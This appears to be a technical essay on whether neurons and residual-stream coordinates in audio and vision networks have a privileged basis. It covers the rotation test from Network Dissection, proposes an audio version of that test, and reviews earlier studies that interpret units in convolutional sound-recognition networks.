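The AST uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In a three-dimensional example, a bark stored as (3, 0, 0) becomes (2, −1, −1). If a rotation first moved the bark to (1.73, 1.73, 1.73), subtracting the average would leave (0, 0, 0).

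This direction is privileged, but it lies at about 88 degrees to every coordinate axis in a 768-dimensional stream, so it doesn't single any of them out. Rotations that leave it fixed still commute with the normalization. Ashkboos and colleagues remove this restriction on rotations by building the subtraction of the average into the matrices that write to the stream. The output doesn't change because no block uses the average. What remains of LayerNorm is an RMSNorm with gains, and the AST's residual stream has no privileged basis.

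A privacy method relies on the same distinction between activations that can and can't be rotated. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) let a user send a language model's embeddings to a server in secretly rotated form. The server runs all the layers on rotated vectors and returns a rotated result. The user's key contains one rotation for the residual stream and, for each block, one for the queries and keys and another for the values. For the feed-forward neurons, the key contains only a permutation, because other rotations would not commute with the activation function. They also replaced the usual normalisation with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. After fine-tuning, their measure of prediction error rose by only 0.4%.

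Theus and colleagues found signs that training makes use of this freedom. They aligned pairs of separately trained transformers by applying a single rotation to the stream, permuting the neurons in each feed-forward layer and matching the attention heads. The aligned weights could then be blended in any proportion with little or no loss of performance. With permutations alone, blending often reduced performance, as one would expect if each training run had settled on its own orientation of the stream. Their models processed images and text, but the algebra is the same for audio because it depends only on the operations.

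### Whisper's encoder

Whisper doesn't meet one of the conditions that leave the AST's residual stream without a privileged basis, because its own stream starts from the output of an activation function. Its encoder takes a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands and a column every 10 milliseconds. According to Radford and colleagues, the spectrogram passes through two convolutions, each with a GELU, and the second halves the number of time steps. A copy of OpenAI's code on Hugging Face confirms that a GELU follows each convolution. The encoder then adds position vectors, and a 30-second clip enters the residual stream as 1,500 vectors.

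The rotation theorem requires a rotated embedding. A language model can get one by rotating its table of word vectors. In Whisper, no weights will generally make the GELU output a rotated vector, because GELU never goes below about −0.17 and a rotated vector can contain far more negative numbers. Whisper's position vectors are also an obstacle because they are fixed sine waves, with a set frequency for each coordinate. The AST learns its position vectors, so it could learn rotated ones.

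Strictly, then, the stream in Whisper's encoder has a privileged basis, but only because of what enters at the start. Everything after that reads from and writes to the stream through linear maps and LayerNorm, as in the AST. With one extra matrix between the position vectors and the first block, the rest of the encoder could be rotated freely. The design somewhat favors features that align with the stream's axes at the entrance, but nothing later favors keeping them aligned. The entry vector stays in the sum through every layer, so some alignment could persist, but we can't tell how much from the architecture alone.

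In the Hugging Face code for Whisper, each block adds the attention output to the residual stream, then the feed-forward output, and returns the sum without applying an activation function. This contradicts *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024), which places GELU activations after the residual blocks. If the paper were right, each sum would pass through an activation function, as in a ResNet, and the axes would be privileged at every depth.

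### HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and the Conformer

HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base, two speech models that learn from recordings without transcripts, appear to put their normalisation in a different place. Where the AST normalises a copy of the stream at the entrance to each block, they normalise the stream itself after each addition:

x′ = LN(x + F(x)).

The gains now multiply a vector that goes to both the next block's matrix and the skip connection to the next addition. The matrix could absorb the gains as before, but the skip connection has no weights to absorb them, so the gains have to stay in the normalisation layer. For the stream to rotate by R, some new set of gains would have to be equivalent to R diag(g) R⁻¹, where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of the old gains. With gains of 2 and 1 and a 45-degree rotation, that product has 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. No set of gains can produce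 the off-diagonal entries, because gains scale each coordinate separately.

Only coordinates with equal gains can mix freely, just as only channels with equal filters can in depthwise convolution. Normalising after the addition doesn't fix the axes by itself. Ashkboos and colleagues write their proof for a stream that is normalised after each addition, and the proof works because their RMSNorm has no gains. In a speech model with this layout, the strength of the effect therefore depends on how far apart training has pushed the gains. If they are all close to 1, the axes are technically privileged, but this may matter little.

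The Conformer, a speech transformer with a convolution module in every block, has a depthwise convolution like ConvNeXt's, but it comes later in the sequence. In the usual design, the module first mixes all the stream's channels with a linear layer, then a gate multiplies pairs of numbers, and then the module applies the depthwise convolution. The linear layer can undo a rotation of the stream, so the convolution doesn't fix the stream's axes. It fixes only the axes of the module's internal vector, which the gate has already fixed. The stream may still have privileged axes, because Conformer blocks usually end by normalising the stream itself, with gains that scale each channel separately.

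### Locations and model families

The line between activations with and without a privileged basis is sharper within each model than between convolutional networks and transformers. The familiar view that convolutional networks have meaningful channels and transformers have arbitrary coordinates is roughly right about architecture, because most hidden vectors in a plain convolutional stack pass through an activation function and most of a transformer's vectors outside the feed-forward layers don't. But removing one ReLU from a ResNet leaves it with a residual stream that has no privileged axes, while Whisper's encoder has a residual stream with privileged axes because of a GELU at its entrance.

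CNN14's channels and the AST's residual stream coordinates differ in both the type of network and the type of location within it, so either difference could explain why someone finds the channels easier to interpret. The AST's feed-forward neurons are the closer counterpart to CNN14's channels, because an activation function acts on both.

The entries below for CNN14, ConvNeXt, the Conformer, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 assume the usual form of each design. Moving one normalisation layer can change whether an activation has a privileged basis, so the code of the exact model is more reliable than these entries.

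| Model | Location | Operation that fixes the axes | Privileged basis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN14 and similar stacks | Channels before and after each ReLU | ReLU; also batch normalisation during training | Yes |
| Any convolutional network with a linear embedding layer | Embedding that only a linear classifier reads | None | No |
| ResNet | Block output | ReLU after the addition | Yes |
| ResNet without the final ReLU | Block output | None after training | No |
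| ConvNeXt | Block output | Depthwise convolution in the next block | Yes, where filters differ |
| AST | Feed-forward neurons | GELU | Yes |
| AST | Value vectors within one head | None | No |
| AST | Residual stream | None; LayerNorm singles out one direction that is not an axis | No |
| Whisper encoder | Residual stream | GELU before the first block; fixed position vectors | Yes, but only through what enters at the start |
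| HuBERT Base, wav2vec 2.0 Base | Residual stream | Gains that act on the stream itself | Yes, where gains differ |
| Conformer | Vector inside the convolution module | Gate and depthwise convolution | Yes |
| Conformer | Residual stream between blocks | Gains of the normalisation that ends each block | Yes, where gains differ |

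## The rotation test for single units

The rotation test compares a layer's neurons with random directions in the same layer. Researchers score the neurons, rotate the axes at random, score the new units in the same way, and compare the results. They need this control because a neuron seems to detect rain if every clip that strongly activates it contains rain, but a random direction might pick out an equally consistent set of clips. In that case, the neurons would be no more useful to examine than any other set of axes.

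### Random directions that look meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made this comparison by eye. To inspect unit i of a layer, they looked for the held-out images x with the largest values of

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

which is the projection of the layer's activation vector φ(x) onto the unit's axis eᵢ. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier of photographs, gave similar results. They concluded that a random basis is as good as the stored one for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning seems to lie in the whole space of activations rather than in the units.

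They reported no score, though, and the top few images are a weak test. In the layer from the earlier example, barks lie along (1, 0) and whistles along (0, 1). Projecting onto the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives 2.4 for a bark of strength 3 and 1.8 for a whistle of strength 3. If each clip holds one sound and no sound is stronger than 3, the top clips will all be barks, and the direction will look like a bark detector. But a whistle of strength 3 still scores higher than a bark of strength 2, which gives 1.6. To detect this mixture, a measure has to include clips that score well below the top ones.

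### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, provided such a measure for image networks. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers. For each unit, the method works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
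2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. For each concept, add up the area where the marked region and the concept overlap, and divide it by the total area that either of them covers.

The result of the last step is the *intersection over union*, or IoU. A unit counts as a detector if its highest IoU with any concept exceeds 0.04, and it takes that concept's label. A layer's score is its number of *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten dog units count once.

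The cut-off is lenient. If a unit's region and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the counts but leave the ranking of networks stable. They also asked people to judge the labels of units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Among the units people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, so the method labels objects much better than simple visual patterns.

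### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. Under the first, most directions in a layer correspond to some concept, so units are readable only because most directions are. Under the second, readable directions are unusual, and training aligns them with the units. A random rotation should leave the number of unique detectors about the same if the first hypothesis is true and reduce it if the second is.

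"Network Dissection" applied a random rotation Q to the 256 channels of conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes. Q was drawn uniformly from all rotations of 256-dimensional space, so each unit of the rotated layer is a weighted sum of all 256 channels. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original.

They also tried partial rotations, written Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). If Q rotates a plane by 60 degrees, Q^0.5 rotates it by 30. The number of detectors fell as α increased. This makes sense if the concept directions lie near the axes, because a small rotation leaves each unit close to where it started.

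A rotation loses no information. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) checked that a network can learn to work with rotated axes. They froze an AlexNet up to its last pooling layer and retrained the layers above it from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet, a large set of object photographs. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene network, which started with more, lost more.

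Zhou and colleagues then compared the best detector for a concept in the original layer with the best one in a rotated layer. For most concepts, the single unit had a higher IoU and more convincing top images. The exception was heads, where the top images for a rotated unit looked highly consistent but its IoU across the whole collection was lower. The bark direction above was misleading in the same way, and this mismatch between top images and IoU probably explains much of the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues.

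A third possibility, which matters a lot for transformers, is that a layer may represent concepts along definite directions that are not its axes. In 256 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/16, so the two are almost perpendicular. Both the stored axes and the rotated ones would then miss most of the concepts, and rotation would not change the count. If the count stays level, a high count therefore supports the first hypothesis, whereas a low one suggests that the concepts lie along other directions or aren't on the list.

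### Removing the activation function

Symmetry calculations by Godfrey and colleagues predict that the ReLU acting on AlexNet's channels is responsible for the drop in detectors, but the drop alone doesn't show this. They ran the rotation test on three ImageNet-trained networks: an ordinary ResNet-50, the modified ResNet-50 with no ReLU on its block outputs, and a ConvNeXt. The modified network still classified 76.1% of images correctly.

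As the rotation increased, the number of interpretable units fell in the ordinary ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet. It stayed level in the modified ResNet-50 and rose in the ConvNeXt. Godfrey and colleagues conclude that the case for studying individual neurons holds only for layers with certain activation functions.

The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units before any rotation. Most directions in their layers, including the axes, matched nothing on the list. Rotation can remove only a few detectors from a layer that has few, so the test could miss a small advantage for the axes. The result for these networks therefore doesn't support Szegedy and colleagues' view that all directions are about equally meaningful.

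The comparison between the two ResNets is the clearest evidence available that the activation function matters. However, Godfrey and colleagues trained the modified network themselves but used existing weights for the ordinary one, so the networks may differ in their training as well as in their activation function.

They also dissected a layer inside the residual blocks, where the result is harder to explain. In the main text, they report that the number of interpretable units there increased with rotation in the modified network, and in an appendix they describe the same tendency for both ResNets. In an ordinary ResNet, ReLUs fix the axes inside the blocks as well as at their outputs. If the appendix is right, a layer can have a privileged basis and still have units that are interpretable less often than random directions.

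### Why ConvNeXt's depthwise convolution doesn't help

ConvNeXt's block outputs have a privileged basis wherever the filters of the next depthwise convolution differ, yet their units did worse than rotated ones. One likely reason is that a depthwise convolution only weakly favours aligning features with channels during training. Unlike a ReLU, a depthwise filter is linear, so mixing two features across channels causes errors only if the features need different filters. If barks and whistles both need averaging over neighbouring positions, for example, two channels with identical averaging filters can represent them at 45 degrees to the channel axes without any error. The skip connection weakens the effect further because it carries everything in the stream past the convolution unchanged.

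That might explain why the axes are no better than random directions, but not why they are worse. The measure may be part of the reason. Godfrey and colleagues plot the fraction of units that detect some concept, whereas Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts detected. Suppose one channel responds to sky and varies far more than all the others. Before the rotation, the layer has one sky unit. Afterwards, every unit contains some of that channel, and many could pass the cut-off for sky. The fraction of interpretable units would rise even though the layer had gained no new concept. It is not known whether this happened in the ConvNeXt.

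### Measures that don't count detectors

All these scores depend on a fixed list of concepts. The original and rotated units are scored against the same list, so gaps in the list can't easily explain an 80% drop, but they do affect how many units count as interpretable. Later methods avoid the fixed list. One that Wu and colleagues describe, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to match a neuron's activations to an open vocabulary. The rotation control is even more important for a method that can find words for almost anything, since it may find words for random directions too.

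*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measures whether a layer's activation vectors cluster around the axes of the privileged basis, without using concepts. Its experiment used new activation functions that single out directions other than the stored axes. After training, the activations clustered only around those directions. This is good evidence that activation functions cause the alignment, since changing the functions changed the alignment. It doesn't show that the new directions are interpretable.

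Other studies test whether the axes matter to a network's performance. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. At every layer, the networks trained to match were significantly more accurate than those trained to avoid, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. However, the measure of alignment also reflects how similar two layers are as a whole, so the networks trained to avoid the reference axes may differ from the reference in other ways too. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) tested whether later layers can learn to invert a random rotation, and concluded that the basis matters but that no single basis is necessary for the same accuracy. *Revisiting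 the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examines how much a unit contributes to accuracy, which is separate from whether it matches a concept.

### A rotation test for audio

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rotation test on an audio model. Bau and colleagues dissected a network trained to predict sound from video frames, but its units respond to images. The closest work is a conference abstract by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They found that axes agree between individual brains, between artificial networks with different designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. Agreement is evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary, but two networks could share an axis that no listener can describe.

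The test would take fairly little compute. CNN14 and the AST are suitable models because public versions of both were trained on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled clips from online videos. The test should cover three locations: the channels of a late convolutional block in CNN14, just after the ReLU; the feed-forward neurons of a late AST layer, just after the GELU; and the AST's residual stream at the same depth. The AST neurons are essential because they are the closest counterpart to CNN14's channels.

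The audio counterpart of a pixel label is a label with a start and an end time. Part of AudioSet has these labels for several hundred kinds of sound. The test should use clips that neither model saw in training. It should also include acoustic labels that software can generate, such as pitch range, loudness and sudden onsets, as Broden does with colour. Without them, a neuron that responds to short, sharp sounds would count as unreadable. Because the labels give only times, each unit's activation should be averaged over frequency before scoring. Averaging, unlike taking the maximum, gives the same result whether it is done before or after rotation.

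Bau and colleagues' score needs adapting. If speech fills 40% of the time steps and a unit's marked region covers 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/40, or 0.0125, so even a perfect speech detector would fail the 0.04 cut-off. *Average precision* avoids this problem. It ranks all time steps by the unit's activation and is high when the labelled steps come near the top. A unit that ranks steps at random scores about p, the fraction of steps that contain the sound, so a suitable scale is

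s = (AP − p) / (1 − p),

which is about 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector. A unit would count as a detector if s exceeds 0.2, with results at other cut-offs reported as well. Since a unit gets several hundred chances to match something, one half of the clips should determine its label and the other half its score. Each unit should also be scored with its sign reversed, because a rotated axis may point away from a sound rather than towards it.

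The test can then compare the number of unique detectors on the stored axes with the numbers from 99 random rotations. If the stored axes are effectively one more random basis, they have a 1-in-100 chance of ranking first. The model processes the clips only once, because each rotation is a matrix multiplication on saved activations. Partial rotations would show whether any drop in detectors is gradual. Repeating the procedure on untrained copies of the models would show how much of that drop comes from the shape of ReLU and GELU outputs rather than from learning. More rotations can't replace more training runs, so drawing much of a conclusion about the architecture requires at least a few separately trained copies of each model.

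Finally, the researcher trains a linear classifier for each sound to get the best single direction they can find for detecting it. The results distinguish a layer with no readable directions from one whose readable directions lie off the axes. In the table, "high" means close to the number of sounds these classifiers detect, and "low" means far below it.

| Hypothesis | CNN14 channels | AST neurons | AST residual stream |
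|---|---|---|---|
| Most directions are readable | High, no drop | High, no drop | High, no drop |
| Activation functions align features with units | Drop | Drop | Low, no drop |
| Convolutional networks align features with units and transformers don't | Drop | Low, no drop | Low, no drop |
| Features lie along definite directions off the axes | Low, no drop | Low, no drop | Low, no drop |

The result for the AST's neurons distinguishes between the second and third rows. A small drop would be ambiguous, because superposition could spread each sound over several neurons and leave their axes only slightly better than random directions.

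CNN14's results are harder to interpret because it normally uses batch normalisation. Zhou and colleagues found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet significantly reduced its unique detectors, although accuracy barely changed (50.5%, compared with about 50.0%). They suggest that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. This explanation is incomplete, because batch normalisation acts on each channel separately, and ResNets, which also use it, had the most unique detectors of the five architectures compared. Still, a weak result for CNN14 might reflect its normalisation rather than anything about sound, and testing a version trained without it would help distinguish the two.

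A drop in the AST's residual stream would fit none of the four rows. It would mean training had favoured axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary.

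## What unit studies of convolutional audio networks found

Most unit studies of convolutional audio networks predate the debate about privileged bases. At least nine papers published between 2015 and 2024 tried to interpret the channels of these networks, eight of them before *Toy Models of Superposition*. They usually treat the channel as the natural unit of study and don't compare it with other directions. Activation functions privilege the axes of most of these channels, so the remaining questions these studies can help settle are whether features align with those axes and whether people can interpret single channels.

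### Filters that act on the waveform

The easiest unit to interpret is a first-layer filter in a network that takes the raw waveform as input, because the filter's weights form a short waveform. Among sounds of equal energy, the one with the same shape as the filter produces the largest output. A researcher can therefore see what the filter responds to by plotting its weights or calculating their frequency spectrum, without choosing any test recordings.

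Li, Qian and Wang (2015), in *Automatic Instrument Recognition in Polyphonic Music Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the first layer of a network that recognises 11 classes of instrument in one-second clips. The layer has 256 filters, each 3,101 samples long. They calculated each filter's spectrum and sorted the filters by their strongest frequency. The filters appeared to be frequency-selective and to divide up the frequency range roughly as the ear does. Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba (2016), in *SoundNet*, plotted much shorter filters, 64 samples or about 3 milliseconds long. They describe a mixture of low and high frequencies, brief wave-like bursts, and patterns that grow or fade.

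Li and colleagues also noticed that many of their filters were shifted copies of each other, which matters for the choice of axes. Take two filters tuned to the same frequency but a quarter of a cycle apart, with shapes cos(ωt) and sin(ωt). Rotating the pair by an angle θ gives

cos θ cos(ωt) + sin θ sin(ωt) = cos(ωt − θ), and
−sin θ cos(ωt) + cos θ sin(ωt) = sin(ωt − θ).

Both rotated filters are still tones of the same frequency, only shifted in time, so frequency selectivity can't distinguish the learned pair from a rotated one. But a random rotation of all 256 filters would mix low frequencies with high ones and give every filter a broad spectrum. If the learned filters have clear peaks at different frequencies, their spectra are enough to establish that frequency aligns with the axes of this layer.

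First-layer filters aren't always tuned to a single frequency band. Koumura, Terashima and Furukawa (2019), in *Cascaded Tuning to Amplitude Modulation for Natural Sound Recognition*, also trained a network on raw waveforms. For each unit, they measured how loud a tone had to be at each frequency to produce a response above a threshold. In the first three layers, the resulting curves had many separate dips, so each unit was sensitive to many unrelated frequencies.

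The spacing of the samples within each filter probably explains much of this. A first-layer filter in the network uses only three samples, spaced 174 apart, in audio with 44,100 samples per second. Raising a tone by 44,100/174, or about 253 Hz, adds exactly one cycle between each sample the filter uses and the next. The filter therefore responds equally strongly to tones at 1,000, 1,253 and 1,507 Hz, whatever its weights. Around the fifth layer, the filters behaved more like a set of band-pass filters, but this pattern became less clear in higher layers.

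Weights in deeper layers act on channels from earlier layers, not on the sound itself, so researchers have to work from a unit's responses. Dong (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Network Achieves Human-level Accuracy in Music Genre Classification*, trained a small network to sort three-second spectrograms into ten genres. Dong then fitted regressions to predict the activation of units in the second pooling layer from the energies in the part of the spectrogram each unit covers. The coefficients, plotted as an image, resembled receptive fields measured in auditory neurons.

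The comparison was made by eye, without an untrained network as a control. The method would also produce an estimated receptive field for any direction. With ordinary regression, the estimate for a weighted sum of units is the same weighted sum of their individual estimates. This holds only approximately for Dong's estimates, which used Lasso, a regression that favours zero coefficients, but mixtures of plausible receptive fields might well look plausible too.

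### Phonemes in a speech recogniser

Krug and Stober developed their neuron activation profiles for the 11-layer speech recogniser described earlier, which predicts letters from spectrograms. They trained it on LibriSpeech, a corpus of read English. The method comes from research on brain waves, where scientists line up many recordings at the moment of some event and average them to remove unrelated activity. A network responds identically each time it receives the same input, so here the averaging removes differences between speakers and pronunciations. For a given layer and phoneme, it works as follows:

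1. **Alignment.** Calculate the layer's activations and the gradient of the predicted letter with respect to each one. The gradient measures how much a small change in the activation would affect the prediction. Centre each example on the moment when the activation multiplied by the absolute gradient is largest.
2. **Averaging.** Average the aligned activations over all examples of the phoneme, then subtract the average over the whole data set.
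3. **Gradient masking.** Average the gradients over the same examples, rescale them to between 0 and 1, and multiply the averaged activations by them. This reduces activity that has little influence on the prediction.

The result is a curve over time for each neuron. LibriSpeech has no phoneme labels, so Krug and Stober obtained them from a separate model that converts spelling into pronunciation.

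They first applied the method to the spectrograms themselves. The profile for /AE/, the vowel in "cat", had high energy near 700 and 1,900 Hz, and the profile for /AA/, the vowel in "father", near 700 and 1,200 Hz. These are the *formants*, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish one vowel from another. For the consonant /T/, energy dropped abruptly at all frequencies. The patterns match what phoneticians would expect, but they show which parts of the input matter to the network and don't describe any of its neurons.

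To interpret neurons, Krug and Stober scored how strongly neuron *n* responds to a phoneme. With Pₙ[i] as the neuron's profile at time i, the score is

rₙ = sign(Σᵢ Pₙ[i]) · Σᵢ |Pₙ[i]|.

Krug and Stober took the five neurons with the largest absolute scores and optimised a single spectrogram to increase the activation of those with positive scores and decrease the activation of those with negative scores. For /AE/ in the second layer, this spectrogram had high energy around 700 and 1,900 Hz, matching the formants. For /T/, it contained several abrupt drops. In deeper layers, the optimised spectrograms were repetitive and unnatural, and they left them out.

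They optimised for five neurons jointly because, they write, class-specificity is distributed across several. This was an assumption from earlier research, not something they tested in the recogniser, but it affects what the formant result means. If three of the neurons have positive scores and two have negative ones, the search maximises

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − p₄ − p₅,

where p₁ is the value of neuron 1 just before its activation function, and so on. That sum is √5 times the projection onto a direction with entries of 0.45 or −0.45 for these five neurons and zero for all the others. The formant pattern therefore belongs to a direction that combines five axes. Elhage and colleagues would call such a direction partially basis-aligned. There is no comparison with five neurons chosen at random, so it is hard to say how special the combination is.

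An earlier experiment came closer to testing single neurons. Krug and Stober (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, arranged each layer's filters in a grid and added a training penalty to make neighbouring filters similar. They hoped that each phoneme would activate its own region, as in maps of brain activity. Such a grid mainly determines the order of the neurons, and each neuron remains a single axis.

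In the second layer, Krug and Stober located the three-by-three region that responded most to a phoneme and optimised inputs for its nine filters, separately and together. Neither procedure gave a pattern typical of the phoneme. /T/ strongly activated many regions, and they concluded that the features were still distributed over the grid. The five best neurons in the other model did produce a recognisable vowel, so the neurons that matter for a phoneme may not have similar filters. But the two models differ in their training, and a region with a high average need not contain the best single neuron.

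Krug and Stober also used the profiles to study which layers distinguish phonemes. They grouped phonemes with similar profiles and found recognisable phonetic categories from layer 10 onwards. A standard measure of cluster separation peaked at layer 9, but the clusters there were large and mixed phonetic categories. Layers 10 and 11 have far more neurons than the others, which probably affected the measure.

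The grouping relies on distances between profiles. A rotation would leave the distances between averaged activations unchanged, and only the alignment and masking steps treat each neuron separately. The phonetic categories are therefore mostly evidence about the layer as a whole.

Beguš and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Intermediate Convolutional Layers in Unsupervised Acoustic Word Classification*, don't study single channels at all. Their classifier learned to sort eight words, such as "ask", "greasy" and "wash", using only speech from another network that was learning to imitate recordings. For each layer, they averaged all the channels after the activation function, a leaky ReLU:

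t = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n,

where C₁ is the output of channel 1 over time. They then fitted regression curves to the averages for 1,067 recordings held back from training. In the fifth layer, the curve for "ask" differed significantly in shape from the curves for all seven other words, although its overall level differed from only three. They also compared the "s" of "ask" with the "sh" of "wash" in 120 recordings. The first layer distinguished them by the shape of the curve and the fourth by its level.

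Apart from a constant factor, this average is the projection onto the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which LayerNorm removes in the AST. This direction is as far from the coordinate axes as possible and wasn't chosen for its meaning, yet it carries detailed phonetic information. It isn't a typical random direction, because after a leaky ReLU it tracks the layer's overall activity. Still, a channel that distinguishes "s" from "sh" is less impressive given that the average of all the channels does too.

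### The clips that activate a unit most

For everyday sounds, researchers have mostly played many clips to a network and listened to the ones that activate a unit most strongly. Aytar and colleagues did this for units in the last hidden layer of SoundNet, a network of eight convolutional layers with a ReLU after each. They had trained it on two million unlabelled videos to predict, from the sound alone, what existing image networks recognised in the pictures. They suggest that it learned detectors for sounds such as bird chirps and cheering crowds, but they show only some of the units and don't say how they chose them. An untrained network or a random direction might produce examples as good as the best of the 1,024 channels.

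*Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) describes an image network and an audio network trained together to judge whether a video frame and one second of audio come from the same video. The units are 512 audio channels, each represented by its largest value in a clip after the ReLU. The test clips cover 34 action classes, such as playing the saxophone or bowling. A class counts as covered if at least four of the top five clips for some unit belong to it.

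| Clips needed in the top five | Classes covered by the trained audio network | Classes covered by an untrained audio network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 of 34 | 1 of 34 |
| 3 | 20 of 34 | 3 of 34 |

The bottom row can be compared with a rough estimate of chance. If five clips were drawn at random from 34 equally common classes, at least three would share a class about 0.8% of the time. Across 512 units, such matches would cover about four classes. The untrained network did no better than this, so training accounts for the trained network's result.

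Most of the errors were reasonable. A unit for tap dancing also responded to pen tapping, and the saxophone unit sometimes responded to a trombone. These units may respond to a sound's acoustic pattern rather than its source, as with coughs and dogs in Kawamura and colleagues' transformer. Maps of where units responded in the spectrogram support this reading. The unit for bass guitars preferred low frequencies, the one for lawnmowers covered a wide range, and the one for tap dancing responded to steps in time.

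SoundNet and *Look, Listen and Learn* illustrate their audio units with video frames because sound can't be printed. The audio networks never received these frames, so readers who use them to judge a unit are judging how the clips look. The scores in *Look, Listen and Learn* avoid this problem because they use action labels.

These unit studies share a general weakness of top clips, which can make a mixed direction look like a detector for one sound. A rotated copy of the trained layer contains everything the network learned, so it might also cover many of the 34 classes. Comparing with the untrained network can't test this, because that network lacks the learned information in any set of axes.

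### Selectivity for music

Kim, Kim and Jeong (2024), in *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks*, measured responses to whole categories of sound instead of top clips. They trained a network with four convolutional layers on part of AudioSet, after removing every clip with a music label. They also found and removed 507 clips with unlabelled music. The units are the final channels, each averaged over the clip after its ReLU. For each unit they calculated a *music-selectivity index*:

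MSI = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average responses to music and to other sounds, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of clips. Units in the top 12.5% responded on average 2.07 times as strongly to music as to other sounds. Kim and colleagues selected the units with one set of clips and measured this ratio with another, so the selection doesn't inflate the ratio.

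Loudness did not explain the ratio, which was still 1.70 when music had only 1/64 of the power of other sounds. On a separate collection of 165 everyday sounds, the ratio was 1.88 for trained networks and 1.03 for untrained ones, even though the top units were picked in the same way for both.

They also cut music into short segments and rearranged them with smooth joins, which preserves the sound of each moment but destroys longer patterns such as melody. With 50-millisecond segments, these units' average response fell from 0.77 to 0.60, while other units' responses barely changed. Rearranging non-musical sounds had a similar but weaker effect, so the units' sensitivity to structure over time isn't specific to music.

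Of the nine papers, only this one *ablates* units, meaning that it sets their activations to zero and measures the effect on performance. Kim and colleagues tested the network only on non-musical sounds. Ablating the most music-selective units reduced performance significantly, and by more than ablating the same number of units with middling or low selectivity. It also reduced performance more than ablating the units with the strongest average responses, so the high activity of the music-selective units can't fully explain the result. Kim and colleagues did not ablate random groups of units, which would have indicated how much the effect varies between arbitrary choices.

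The ablation suggests that the units are more important than they seemed, and that "music" is a less accurate label for them. A pure music detector would not help a network that never learned to detect music, but these units help it to recognise other sounds. Kim and colleagues suggest that music shares key features with natural sounds in general. They mention earlier findings that a unit's selectivity for a class is a poor guide to its importance, and suggest that their units are an exception because they represent general features. If so, there is probably a better description of the units than "responds more to music", although that description is true.

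The classification results also raise doubts about how much the selective units explain. A linear classifier that used only these units distinguished music from other sounds with an average precision of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for one that used the whole layer, so some of the information about music lies elsewhere in the layer. A bank of 263 hand-designed filters also reached 0.83, though its most selective filter responded only 1.12 times as strongly to music as to other sounds. A set of units can therefore carry a lot of information about a property even if no single unit is very selective for it.

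### Tuning to amplitude modulation

Koumura and colleagues borrowed their method from physiologists who record single neurons. Their network has 13 layers of 128 channels and assigns 0.19-second pieces of sound to 18 categories of animal and environmental noise. They played it white noise that grew louder and softer at a steady rate, known as *amplitude modulation*, and recorded every channel. They used two measures at each modulation rate. One is the channel's average activity. The other is its synchrony with the modulation:

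synchrony = |Σₜ a(t) exp(2πi f_m t / f_s)| / Σₜ a(t),

where a(t) is the activation at sample t, f_m is the modulation rate and f_s is the number of samples per second. A constant activation gives 0, and one that is active at only a single point of each cycle gives 1. Their activation function can go as low as −1, so they first added 1 to every activation.

No channel in the first two layers was tuned to any rate, in either its synchronisation or its average activity. By the fifth layer, many channels synchronised best with particular rates, and these rates were slower in higher layers. From about the ninth layer, the average activity of many channels also varied with the rate. Tuning in the auditory system changes in a similar way from the ear to the cortex.

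This study has the most thorough controls for learning. Before training, no channel had clear tuning. Training on shuffled category labels left very few tuned channels in the middle layers, and training on scrambled waveforms shifted their tuning to much faster rates. A network trained only to copy the last value of its input developed little tuning in its upper layers. Across 39 architectures, the more accurate networks tended to resemble the auditory system more closely (a rank correlation of 0.51). A second set of networks trained on speech gave similar results.

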